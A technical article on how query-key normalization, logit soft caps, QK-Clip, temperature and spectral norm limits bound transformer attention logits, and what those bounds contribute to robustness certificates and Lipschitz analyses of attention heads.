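# Bounding attention logits with query-key normalization, caps and temperature: what it adds to safety certificates and what it costs

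## Attention logits, sensitivity and certificates

Transformers are the neural networks inside today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and passes information between tokens through attention layers. An attention layer computes a score, called the attention logit, for every pair of tokens, then turns these scores into weights that set how much information one token takes from another. In the standard design, the scores have no upper limit over all possible inputs, because longer token vectors give larger scores.

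That makes it harder to prove how far a model's behavior can shift when its input changes, because the proof has to cover the worst input, which may produce very large logits. Developers of large models also often bound or restrain logits to keep training stable.

### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel with separate learned matrices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the head its standard form. Take one position in the text. The head multiplies the token vector at that position by a learned matrix to get a query, q. From each token j that the position can see, it computes a key k_j and a value v_j with two more matrices. Three steps follow:

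s_j = (q · k_j) / √d_k

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

y = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n

The query and each key have d_k entries. The first line gives the attention logit, which is different from the output logits that a language model produces for each possible next token. The second line is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so the head's output y is a weighted average of the values.

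Dividing by √d_k corrects for the dimension of the queries and keys. If the entries of q and k_j are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so its typical size grows like √d_k. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Under those assumptions, the division gives the logits variance 1, but it sets no upper limit on their size.

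As a small example, let d_k be 4, so √d_k is 2. Let the query be (2, 0, 2, 0) and the values be single numbers.

| Token | Key | Value | Logit | Weight | Logit, query doubled | Weight, query doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.867 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.117 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | −10 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.016 |

Doubling the query raises the output from 5.75 to 8.51. It doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but it squares the ratio between any two attention weights, so token 1 goes from 2.7 times the weight of token 2 to 7.4 times.

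Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so only the differences between logits affect the attention weights. The logit spread, the largest logit minus the smallest for one query on one input, is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured this spread in Google's open models Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across heads in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, where the maximum was 32.7. At a spread of 5.7, the heaviest token gets about 300 times the weight of the lightest.

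The temperature τ is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Halving it has the same effect on the weights as doubling the query. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit (if there is no tie), and at a very high temperature the weights become nearly equal.

### How sensitive is a head?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives some simple examples. The function tanh has a constant of 1 because its slope never exceeds 1. The exponential function has no finite constant because its slope grows without limit, but on inputs between 0 and 1 its slope stays below 2.72. A constant is global if it holds over all inputs and local if it holds only over a stated set.

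Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax, despite its exponentials, has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/2. Its output therefore changes by at most half as much as its logits, measured in any p-norm, the family of length measures that includes Euclidean length. With a temperature τ the constant becomes 1/(2τ), so a lower temperature increases the worst-case sensitivity to changes in the logits.

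The effect at a particular set of weights can be milder. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) derives an exact formula for the total size of the weight changes across tokens when each logit may move by a small amount. The largest total change per unit of logit movement is θ/τ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is large when some group of tokens holds close to half of the weight. In the example above, θ is 0.89 with the original query and 0.46 with the doubled one, so the sharper head is less sensitive to its logits. But its logits also move twice as far when a key moves, because the query multiplies the key, so sharpness alone does not make a head safe.

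Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys. Both depend on the tokens, so their product can change arbitrarily fast when the vectors are long.

### Certificates and their gaps

A certificate is a computed, provable upper bound on the worst case over a set of inputs. The set usually contains every input within some distance of an actual input, and that distance is called the perturbation radius.

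If the query in the three-token example can move by any vector of length at most 0.1, while the keys and values stay fixed, the output can rise from 5.75 to at most about 5.94. This is the true worst case, which is easy to find here but usually hard to find in a trained network.

A certifier could first bound how far each logit can move. The first logit can move by at most 0.07 in either direction, so its logit width, the full distance it can travel, is 0.14. The second can move by at most 0.05 either way and the third by 0.07. The certifier could then set the first logit to the top of its interval and the other two to the bottom, which gives an output of 6.11. No single query within the radius moves all three logits this way at once, so 6.11 is above the true maximum. It is still a certificate because no query within the radius can produce a larger output.

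A cruder one needs even less information. Ataei (2026) shows in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the total change in the weights is at most half the range of the changes in the logits. That range is at most 0.14 here, so the weights shift by at most 0.07 in total. Since the values lie between −10 and 10, the output rises by at most 0.71, and the certificate is 6.46.

The certificate gap is the distance between the certificate and the true worst case. It is a little under 0.2 for the first method and a little over 0.5 for the second. Ataei also reports a relative gap, which divides the gap by the width of the range of outputs the perturbation can produce. In the example, the output ranges from about 5.56 to 5.94, so the relative gap of the better certificate is a little under one half. A real head outputs a vector, so the certificate bounds the dot product of that vector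 with one chosen direction, such as the head's direct contribution to the difference in score between two possible next tokens.

Suppose the output must stay below 6 to meet a safety requirement. The head meets it, because its true worst case is 5.94, but the certificate of 6.11 fails to prove this. Another head whose output can reach 6.11 might receive the same certificate, so we can't tell from the certificate alone whether a head can exceed the limit or the bound is too loose.

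Searching for a bad input can show that a head is fragile, by finding an allowed input with an output above 6, but it can't show that the head is safe, because the search may have missed a worse input. Ataei objects that earlier verifiers for attention give no guarantee of how close their bounds are to the true worst case, so a weak result could mean either a fragile head or a loose bound.

The same ambiguity affects certificates that rest on a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard rule for a classifier. If the top class leads by a margin m, and the classifier's Lipschitz constant is K in Euclidean length, then no perturbation shorter than m/(√2·K) changes the predicted class. With a margin of 3 and a constant of 10, the certified radius is 0.21. But certifiers rarely know K exactly. The upper bound that is easiest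 to compute multiplies the layers' constants together, and Luo and colleagues describe it as typically loose. If this bound is 100 when the true constant is 10, the certified radius falls to 0.021, which makes the model look ten times as fragile as it is.

Tighter certificates need a better description of each component, and quadratic constraints are widely used for this. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) took them from robust control, which designs controllers for systems with uncertain parts. The method replaces a nonlinear component with a quadratic inequality that its input and output always satisfy. For example, the output of y = tanh(x) always lies between 0 and x, so y(y − x) ≤ 0. Anything a certifier proves for all pairs (x, y) that satisfy this inequality also holds for tanh, because the function's own pairs are among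 them. To find a proof, the certifier multiplies the available inequalities by non-negative numbers and adds them up, looking for a combination that implies the desired bound. The search for these multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem in which certain matrices may have no negative eigenvalues, and standard solvers handle it. The certified bound can be looser than the true one partly because it also covers pairs that satisfy the inequality but that the function never produces. More inequalities exclude more of these pairs but make the computation larger.

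### What moves, and how to measure it

Most of these certificates concern token vectors and have little direct bearing on text. Ataei perturbs the normalized input vectors of a GPT-2 attention head, letting each move in any direction within a radius of 0.1% to 5% of its length. Swapping a word replaces one vector with another that may lie far outside that radius, so a certificate for small movements of the vectors does not show that a model withstands rewording.

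Text requires other tools, such as the certificates Luo and colleagues describe, which count character insertions, deletions and replacements. Another option is to list the allowed substitutes for each word. Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case over such lists for a single attention head. With ten candidates at each of 20 positions, there are 10^20 possible inputs, but the method needs only about 2,000 query-key scores.

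When tokens are represented as vectors, the size of a perturbation depends on how the changes to individual tokens are combined. One convention takes the length of the largest change to any single token. The other, the Frobenius norm, takes the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the changes. If each of 10,000 tokens moves by 0.01, the perturbation has size 0.01 under the first convention and 1 under the second. Emadi points out that converting a bound from one to the other can loosen it by a factor of up to the square root of the sequence length.

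This explains some results that seem to conflict. Emadi measures the worst token, and the resulting bound for attention on bounded inputs does not grow with the length of the text, because averaging the values cannot produce a vector longer than the longest value. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) sums over tokens and obtains a local bound that grows with the square root of the length. It measured slower growth, roughly with the fourth root, on real text in BERT and GPT-2, and constructed adversarial inputs that reach the square-root rate. Two Lipschitz constants for attention are comparable only if they use the same convention and cover the same set of inputs.

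Suppose a model has a logit bound B, meaning that every attention logit stays between −B and B whatever the input. No logit width can then exceed 2B, however large the perturbation. In the three-token example, a logit bound of 1 would cap the weight on any single token at 79%, while the doubled query put 87% on the first. The remaining questions are how much this guarantee improves the certificates one can compute and what the model loses in exchange.

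## The ways of bounding logits and the bound each one gives

A designer who wants to limit attention logits can fix the lengths of the queries and keys, squash the logits themselves, or restrict the weights that produce the queries and keys. Most of the resulting bounds rest on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product by the lengths of its two vectors:

|q · k| ≤ ‖q‖ · ‖k‖

The two sides are equal when the vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The attention formula allows both cases, so a certifier given only the lengths can't use a smaller bound.

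### Normalizing queries and keys

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, introduced QK normalization for translation between languages with little training data. They divided each query and each key by its own length and multiplied the dot product by a single learned number g:

s = g · (q / ‖q‖) · (k / ‖k‖)

The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which lies between −1 and 1. So |s| ≤ |g| for every input, and B = |g|.

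Multiplying by g replaces the usual division by √d_k. Cosines alone differ by at most 2, which is too little for the softmax to give irrelevant words near-zero weight. Henry and colleagues started g at log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. In their experiments L was between 72 and 79 tokens, so the logit bound started between 12.3 and 12.6. Training could then raise or lower g.

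Recent language models mostly divide by the root mean square (RMS) of the entries instead of the length. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write this form as:

q̂ = γ_q ⊙ q / √(mean(q²) + ε)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, γ_q is a vector of learned gains that all tokens share, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same formula applies to keys, with their own gains γ_k. The logit is then q̂ · k̂ / √d_h, where d_h is the head width, the number of entries in one head's query.

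To get the bound, start with the query before the gains. Its squared length is

d_h · Σq² / (Σq² + d_h·ε)

which is less than d_h whatever q is. So its length is below √d_h, and ε can only shorten it. The gains can lengthen it by a factor of at most max|γ_q|, the largest gain in absolute value. Most language models then apply rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries in its query and key. Rotation doesn't change length, so the limit survives if the rotation comes after the normalization, as it does in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the dot product is below d_h · max|γ_q| · max|γ_k|, and dividing by √d_h gives:

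B = √d_h · max|γ_q| · max|γ_k|

With a head width of 128 and all gains equal to 1, B is 11.3.

The bound depends heavily on the gains. Han and colleagues approximate the length of a normalized query by the length of the gain vector. That's reasonable for a query whose entries have similar sizes, but a certificate also has to cover a query whose length is all in the entry with the largest gain. Suppose 127 of the 128 gains are 1 and the last is 5, for both queries and keys. The approximation gives logits of up to 13.4, while the bound is 283.

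A certifier can sometimes get a tighter bound than this formula gives. Rotary embeddings mix entries only within a pair, so the certifier can multiply the largest query gain in each pair by the largest key gain in the same pair, then use the largest of these products. If the query gain of 5 and the key gain of 5 are in different pairs, the bound falls from 283 to 57.

QK normalization does not keep the learned gains near 1. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a self-driving system, reports a largest observed logit of 5,125 for a version with QK normalization. With unit gains, even the undivided dot product would stay below the head width, so learned parameters must account for most of that logit's size. The gains are fixed once training ends, so anyone with the weights can compute B.

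The constant ε does not affect the logit bound, but it does affect sensitivity. If ε is zero, a tiny change to a query close to zero can reverse its direction. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to have a Lipschitz bound, sets ε to zero, which may make such a bound impossible.

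### One head or the whole layer

*SwiftQK* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2026) distinguishes headwise normalization, which uses one RMS factor per head, from layerwise normalization, which uses one for the joined queries of all heads and another for the joined keys. The open language models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 use the layerwise form.

The difference looks minor, but it changes the bound by a factor equal to the number of heads. Take 32 heads of width 128 with unit gains. The joined query has 4,096 entries, so its length is below 64. Layerwise normalization doesn't fix how the heads share that length. If an input makes the queries and keys of 31 heads almost vanish, the remaining head can have a query and a key of length close to 64 each. Their dot product can approach 4,096, and division by √128 leaves 362. In general, for H heads:

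B = H · √d_h · max|γ_q| · max|γ_k|

In many models, several query heads share one key head, which shortens the joined key. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, the bound is 181.

For any one pair of tokens, only one head can come close to the limit, because by Cauchy–Schwarz across heads, the absolute logits of all 32 heads sum to less than 362 when no keys are shared. Their average is therefore below 11.3, the bound that headwise normalization gives for each head separately. A certifier that treats heads one by one still has to use 362 for every head, unless it can show from the weights that no input concentrates the query and key lengths so heavily in one head.

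The normalization that gives the looser bound is also slower to run. Servers often split a layer's heads across several GPUs, and a layerwise factor depends on all the heads, so the GPUs have to communicate to compute it. Kim, Han and Kim measured that the standard implementation takes about 30% of prompt-processing time for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 on four GPUs, and most of that time is spent on communication.

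Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of the full keys. QK normalization needs the RMS of each full key, so the two seemed incompatible. Han and colleagues showed that it is enough to also store the inverse of the key's RMS, which is one extra number per token and group of heads. In exact arithmetic the logits equal those of ordinary QK normalization, so any bound on those logits still holds. Their version separately normalizes the 128-entry content part and the 64-entry rotary part of each query and key. With unit gains, the dot products of these parts are below 128 and 64. Dividing their sum by √192, the usual scale for that total width, gives a logit bound of 13.9.

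### Capping the logits themselves

A soft cap applies a squashing function to the finished logit:

s ← c · tanh(s / c)

Since tanh is strictly between −1 and 1, the result is between −c and c, so B = c. This bound holds for any queries, keys or weights. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its open models of that name, sets c to 50 in every attention layer and to 30 for the model's output logits, citing Bello and colleagues (2016) for the technique.

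With a cap of 50, a logit of 10 becomes 9.9, a logit of 50 becomes 38.1, and a logit of 200 becomes 49.97, so small logits barely change. The capping function always increases, so the ranking of tokens stays the same. Its slope never exceeds 1, so a change in the original logit never causes a larger change in the capped one. If a certifier knows that the original logit lies between 100 and 200, it can apply the cap to both ends to get the exact range of the capped logit, about 48.2 to 50. This shrinks the width of the range from 100 to about 1.8.

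A cap of 50 is loose because it permits a logit spread of 100, about three times the largest spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B.

Software that runs the model can leave out the cap. Fast attention programs compute the logits in small blocks and never store them all, so a programmer has to build the cap into the program itself. Some widely used ones lacked it when Google released Gemma 2. In *Default attention to eager implementation*, lysandre of Hugging Face traced most of the issues with Gemma 2 to two of these fast programs being on by default, and changed the default to a slower implementation that computes the logits explicitly. Without the cap, the bound of 50 doesn't hold for the same weights, so a certificate that relies on the cap covers only software that applies it.

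### Clipping weights when logits grow

QK-Clip leaves the attention formula alone and changes the weights during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced it for its Kimi K2 model, which it trained with Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of each weight update nearly equal. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, restate the rule. After each optimizer step, take the largest logit S_max that a head has produced since the previous step, and compare it with a threshold T:

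f = min(1, T / S_max)

W_Q ← √f · W_Q and W_K ← √f · W_K

Here W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, so multiplying each by √f multiplies every logit in the head by f. If T is 100 and the largest logit was 150, then f is 2/3, both matrices shrink by about 18%, and the token pair that produced 150 would now produce 100. If the largest logit was below 100, f is 1 and nothing changes.

Kimi K2's threshold was 100, and *DriveZero* uses 1,000. *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' report on a language model with 314 billion parameters, gives a threshold of 100 for the main training run and 200 for a later stage with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. In Motif 3, five query heads share each key head. In preliminary experiments, splitting the shrinkage equally between queries and keys repeatedly reduced the shared key weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached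 zero. Motif Technologies therefore shrank the keys less, multiplying the main part of the key weights by f^0.31 and the matching query weights by f^0.69, so that the product is still f.

This rule doesn't give the logit bound a certifier needs, mainly because the finished model computes ordinary dot-product attention and nothing in it prevents a logit of 500 on an unfamiliar input. S_max is the largest logit on the training batches, and a different input may align a query and a key more closely or produce longer query and key vectors. The rule also checks the largest logit rather than the largest absolute value, so a logit of −1,000 wouldn't trigger it. Motif Technologies checks only every ten steps, so logits can grow between checks.

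*One QK Channel, Many Sources* describes a stricter variant, which multiplies the lengths of the longest query and the longest key, divides by √d_h, and shrinks the weights if the result exceeds the threshold. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this result bounds the absolute value of the logit for every possible pairing of the measured queries and keys, but not for tokens outside that set.

Anson and Aitchison propose a related method that limits how far logits move in each training step. It makes the learning rate of the query weights inversely proportional to the size of the key weights, and vice versa. Logits can still grow over many steps, so this method doesn't bound them either.

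### Temperature and scale

A limit on the temperature bounds the logits only if something else bounds the dot product. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), each layer computes its own temperature from its input and clips it to a fixed range. The queries and keys aren't normalized, however, so neither the dot product nor the logit is bounded. A perturbation to the input can also change the temperature, so a certifier has to track that too.

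With cosines in place of dot products, the limit works. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer V2*, used cosine attention in large vision models after finding that a few pairs of pixels dominated the attention of some heads:

s_ij = cos(q_i, k_j) / τ + b_ij

The temperature τ is learned separately for each head and layer and must stay above 0.01. The term b_ij depends only on the relative position of the two image patches. The cosine term lies between −100 and 100, so B is at most 100 plus the largest absolute value of b_ij. An attention window has finitely many relative positions, so a certifier can get every b_ij from the trained model. These position terms don't change with the content of the image, so they add nothing to the logit width, which is at most 200 for any perturbation. This has the same form as the method of Henry and colleagues with g = 1/τ, but the floor on τ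 keeps g below 100. A head that learns a temperature of 0.1 has a cosine term of at most 10.

*nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) normalizes almost everything in the network, including the weight matrices after each training step. It scales queries and keys to unit length after the rotary embedding, multiplies both by the same learned vector s_qk, and multiplies their dot product by √d_h, whereas the standard design divides by it. The dot product of two random unit vectors has variance 1/d_h, so multiplying by √d_h restores a variance of 1. The resulting bound is B = √d_h · max(s_qk²), or 11.3 for a head width of 128 when the learned factors are 1, the same as for headwise RMS normalization. The paper lists the normalization of queries and keys as optional, but this bound depends on it.

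Both forms inherit the factor √d_h from Vaswani and colleagues' assumption that queries and keys behave like random vectors. Newhouse and colleagues object that queries and keys may align more closely than random vectors do, and perfect alignment calls for division by d_h. The logit is then:

s = (q · k) / d_h, so |s| ≤ RMS(q) · RMS(k)

If queries and keys have an RMS of at most 1, dividing their dot product by the head width d_h gives B = 1 at any head width. *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* (2024) divides by d_h because this permits a proof of how sensitive attention is to its inputs, and reports that a rigorous bound of the same kind is not possible when dividing by √d_h.

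Changing the scale bounds the logits only if the lengths of the queries and keys are also limited. A bound of 1 is severe because it limits the difference between any two logits to 2, so no token can get more than 7.4 times the weight of another in the same head.

### Limiting the weights

The remaining approach bounds the lengths of queries and keys through the matrices that produce them. The spectral norm of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. So a query made from the token vector x by the query matrix W_Q has length at most ‖x‖ · ‖W_Q‖.

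In most current models, an RMS normalization layer comes just before attention. It keeps the length of x below √d_model · max|γ_x|, where d_model is the number of entries in a token vector and γ_x is the layer's gain vector. Applying this to the query and the key gives:

B = d_model · max|γ_x|² · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ / √d_h

With 4,096 entries per token, a head width of 128, unit gains and spectral norms of 1, B is 362. This equals the layerwise bound because in both cases a single head can receive the full Euclidean norm of a 4,096-entry vector.

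A standard head has no logit bound by itself, but a normalization layer in front of it gives any finished model a finite bound, including one trained with QK-Clip. Ordinary training does nothing to keep this bound small, and doubling both spectral norms raises it from 362 to 1,448. Some models add a learned bias vector to each query and key, which adds to their length. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes logits of about 4,800 in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to such biases.

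Several methods keep the spectral norms down. Anson and Aitchison describe σReparam, which writes each weight matrix as a learned number times a matrix with a spectral norm of 1. The bound then depends on the learned numbers, much as it depends on the gains in QK normalization. Newhouse and colleagues instead choose a maximum norm before training and enforce it after every step, either by rescaling the whole matrix or by applying a polynomial that shrinks only the large singular values. Unlike QK-Clip, these methods use the weights rather than the logits on a batch, so the limit also holds for inputs that were not in the training data.

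Weight decay has the same effect when combined with Muon. If each update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η, and weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, then growth and shrinkage balance at a spectral norm of 1/λ. Weights that start below this value can't exceed it. For λ = 0.1, the limit is 10 for each matrix, and the logit bound in the example above becomes 36,200, which is valid for every input but far too large to be of much use.

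Newhouse and colleagues also remove the normalization layers, so they need another limit on the token vectors. They cap the RMS of the initial token vectors at 1, then calculate from the weights how much each layer can add. The logit bound in a late layer therefore depends on the weights of all earlier layers.

The table gives the bound for each practice. The examples assume 32 heads of width 128 without shared keys, token vectors with 4,096 entries, and learned gains of 1, except where the number comes from a named model.

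| Practice | Logit bound B | Example | Holds for every input? | Can training move it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-length queries and keys, learned scale g | \|g\| | 12.3 to 12.6 at the start (Henry and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, through g |
| Headwise RMS normalization | √d_h · max\|γ_q\| · max\|γ_k\| | 11.3 | Yes | Yes, through the gains |
| Layerwise RMS normalization | H · √d_h · max\|γ_q\| · max\|γ_k\| | 362 | Yes | Yes, through the gains |
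| Soft cap | c | 50 (Gemma 2) | Yes, if the software applies the cap | No |
| QK-Clip | None | Threshold of 100 on training batches (Kimi K2) | No | No bound to move |
| Clamped temperature, ordinary dot products | None | None | No | No bound to move |
| Cosine attention, τ above 0.01 | 1/τ + max\|b_ij\| | At most 100 plus the position term (Swin Transformer V2) | Yes | Yes, but the cosine term stays within ±100 |
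| nGPT scaling | √d_h · max(s_qk²) | 11.3 | Yes | Yes, through s_qk |
| Division by d_h, queries and keys with RMS at most 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No, unless learned gains follow the normalization |
| Spectral norm limits on normalized inputs | d_model · max\|γ_x\|² · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ / √d_h | 362 for spectral norms of 1 | Yes | Only below the enforced limit, if the input gains are fixed |

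## What proofs say about sensitivity once logits are bounded

A logit bound limits how far the attention weights can move. Many certificates also depend on how quickly the weights change as the input changes, and a head with bounded logits can still be arbitrarily sensitive to small input changes. A head's slope at a given input is the largest ratio of output change to input change for very small changes. The head has a Lipschitz constant only if its slope stays below some fixed number on every input.

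### A token at zero

Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant, using an example that needs only one number per token. The logit of token i against token j is a·x_i·x_j, where a is the product of the query weight and the key weight, and the value of each token is the token itself. If x_i is zero, all the logits in its row are zero, so attention is uniform and the output at position i is the plain average of the tokens. The slope of that output with respect to x_i is:

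a · Var(x_1, …, x_n) + 1/n

The variance appears because, when a is positive, raising x_i slightly above zero gives large tokens higher logits and small tokens lower ones. The average then shifts toward the large tokens, and it shifts faster when the tokens are further apart. Since the variance has no upper bound, the slope is unbounded too.

With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 100 and −100, the output at the first position is 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, the logits of the other two become 1 and −1, and the output rises to 57.5. The general proof, for token vectors and any p-norm, uses the same reasoning. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't change the result.

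### Which remedies survive the example

A soft cap doesn't change the head's slope in this example, because every logit is zero and the function c·tanh(s/c) has a slope of 1 there. With Gemma 2's cap of 50, the logit of 1 becomes 0.9999 and the output still jumps to 57.5. Limiting the values as well wouldn't be enough, because keys with large norms still turn a tiny change in the query into a large change in the logits.

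If a cap keeps all logits between −B and B, the share of attention that can shift from one group of tokens to another is at most tanh(B). This limit is 76% when B is 1, but when B is 11.3 it is within about three parts in ten billion of 100%, so in practice the cap doesn't restrict how far attention can shift.

QK normalization removes the effect of long keys, since a key of 100 and a key of 10,000 both become almost exactly 1. But the normalized query, q/√(q² + ε), is still very sensitive to changes in q near zero. Its slope at the origin is 1/√ε, which is 1,000 if ε is one millionth. For RMS normalization with gains γ, the slope is largest at the origin, where it equals max|γ|/√ε. If ε is zero, the normalized query jumps from −1 to 1 as the query crosses zero, so the head isn't continuous and has no Lipschitz constant.

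A positive ε therefore gives the attention weights a finite slope, but the output's slope can still be unbounded because the output averages values of unbounded size. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) normalized the values too in *LipsFormer*, and proved that the resulting attention is Lipschitz as long as the weight matrices have bounded norms. They note that the cosine attention of Swin Transformer V2 is not Lipschitz, because it leaves the values unnormalized. Nair later improved the constant in their theorem, but describes the method as normalizing only queries and keys, and the theorem is false without normalized values.

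Another remedy is to bound the attention layer's input. Kim and colleagues point out that dot-product attention is continuously differentiable, so it has a Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded set of inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves a version that treats the tokens as a probability distribution, which also allows comparison of inputs of different lengths. Most current models normalize the input to attention, which bounds the queries, keys and values, so they don't need QK normalization to get a Lipschitz constant.

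Kim and colleagues also proposed replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key. These logits have no lower limit, but the head still has a Lipschitz constant on all inputs of a given length if queries and keys share the same matrix. Distant tokens then get almost no weight, so they can't change the output much. When changes are measured by their largest entry, the main factor in the bound grows only logarithmically with input length. For a head width of 128, it rises from about 18 at 1,000 tokens to about 42 at a million. Qi and colleagues object that sharing the matrix makes the head less expressive and hurts training.

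So bounded logits are neither sufficient nor necessary for a Lipschitz constant. The table shows the slope at the first position for the tokens 0, t and −t, with all weights set to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁶.

| Head | Slope for t = 10 | Slope for t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 67 | 67 million |
| Soft cap of 50 | 67 | 67 million |
| QK normalization | 6,667 | 6.7 million |
| QK normalization and normalized values | 1,000 | 1,000 |
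| Normalized layer input, ordinary dot product | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Normalized layer input and QK normalization | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| Squared distance, shared matrix | 1 | 1 |

For t = 10, QK normalization makes the slope a hundred times larger, because it magnifies a query near zero. The slopes of two normalizations in a row multiply, which explains the 667,000. These slopes hold only for very small movements. With QK normalization alone, the slope holds only if the first token moves by much less than 0.001, the square root of ε.

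LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Whether it is Lipschitz depends on whether the formula includes ε, a small constant added to the variance. Qi and colleagues analyze the formula without ε and correctly call it non-Lipschitz. Emadi includes ε and proves that the Lipschitz constant is at most max|γ|/√ε. Emadi leaves the extension to RMS normalization open, but a direct calculation gives the same bound for the normalization layer itself.

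### What QK normalization adds when the input is already normalized

If the layer's input is normalized, the logits and the slope are already finite. QK normalization changes how they depend on the weights.

The spectral norms of the query and key matrices drop out of the logit bound and reappear in the slope, divided by the length of the query or key. The derivative that Qi and colleagues compute for a normalized query contains the factor

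1 / √(‖q‖² + ε)

multiplied by the query matrix. If training doubles the query matrix, the query doubles too and the ratio stays almost the same. The slope then depends on the direction of the token vector, and it is large when the query matrix nearly cancels that vector.

The next table assumes a head of width 128 with spectral norms and gains of 1, token vectors of length 64 (an RMS of 1 over 4,096 entries), and a query and key of equal length. The logit slope is the most that one logit can change per unit of movement when both of its tokens move.

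| Length of query and key | Largest logit, no QK normalization | Logit slope, no QK normalization | Largest logit, QK normalization | Logit slope, QK normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| 11.3 | 11.3 | 2 | 11.3 | 2 |
| 64 | 362 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0.35 |

QK normalization makes the head less sensitive when queries and keys are longer than √d_h, here 11.3, and more sensitive when they are shorter. It also raises the worst-case sensitivity over all normalized inputs. A query matrix that turns 4,096 entries into 128 maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, so if the head has no query bias, some full-length token vectors have a query of exactly zero. At such a token, the logit slope can reach about 1,000 when ε is 10⁻⁶, compared with at most 11.3 without QK normalization.

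A certifier can avoid this worst case by considering only the queries that the perturbation can produce. If the query has length 20 at the actual input and the perturbation can move it by a distance of at most 2, every query in that set has length at least 18. The normalized query then changes by at most √128/18, or about 0.63, per unit of change in the query.

### The slope of the softmax

The next step is from logits to weights. If the logits move by small amounts u_j, the weight a_j changes by

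a_j · (u_j − ū) / τ

where ū is the average of the u's under the current weights. Tokens whose logits rise by more than this average gain weight and the others lose it.

The largest possible effect depends on how one measures the changes. In Euclidean length, Nair's constant of 1/2 at temperature 1 is the smallest that holds for all inputs. With three or more tokens, the slope approaches 1/2 only when two tokens each hold nearly half of the weight. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary, and at least one used 1/4, which is too small to give a valid certificate.

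At a particular set of weights, Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a bound that needs only the two largest weights, p₁ and p₂:

Euclidean slope ≤ p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

For the three-token example from the first section, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, this gives 0.386. The exact slope is 0.371.

Emadi's identity measures the logit changes by the largest one and the weight changes by their sum. The worst case is to raise the logits of one group of tokens, S, and lower all the others by the same amount. If the group holds a share p(S) of the weight, the total change per unit of logit movement is 4·p(S)·(1 − p(S))/τ. Choosing the worst group gives

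θ(p) = 4 · max over S of p(S) · (1 − p(S))

and the slope is exactly θ(p)/τ. So θ measures how evenly some split of the tokens can divide the attention. In the three-token example, θ was 0.89 because the best split puts token 1, with a weight of 0.665, on one side. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are far from uniform, but the first two add up to one half, so θ is 1. To make θ small, one token has to dominate. At a weight of 0.9 for the top token, θ is 0.36, and at 0.99 it is 0.04.

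The choice of measure matters a great deal for uniform attention over 1,000 tokens, where the Euclidean slope is only 0.001 but θ is 1. Raising half of the logits by 0.01 and lowering the other half by 0.01 is a change of Euclidean length 0.32, although no single logit moves by more than 0.01. The resulting total shift in attention is therefore small relative to the Euclidean length but large relative to the largest single change.

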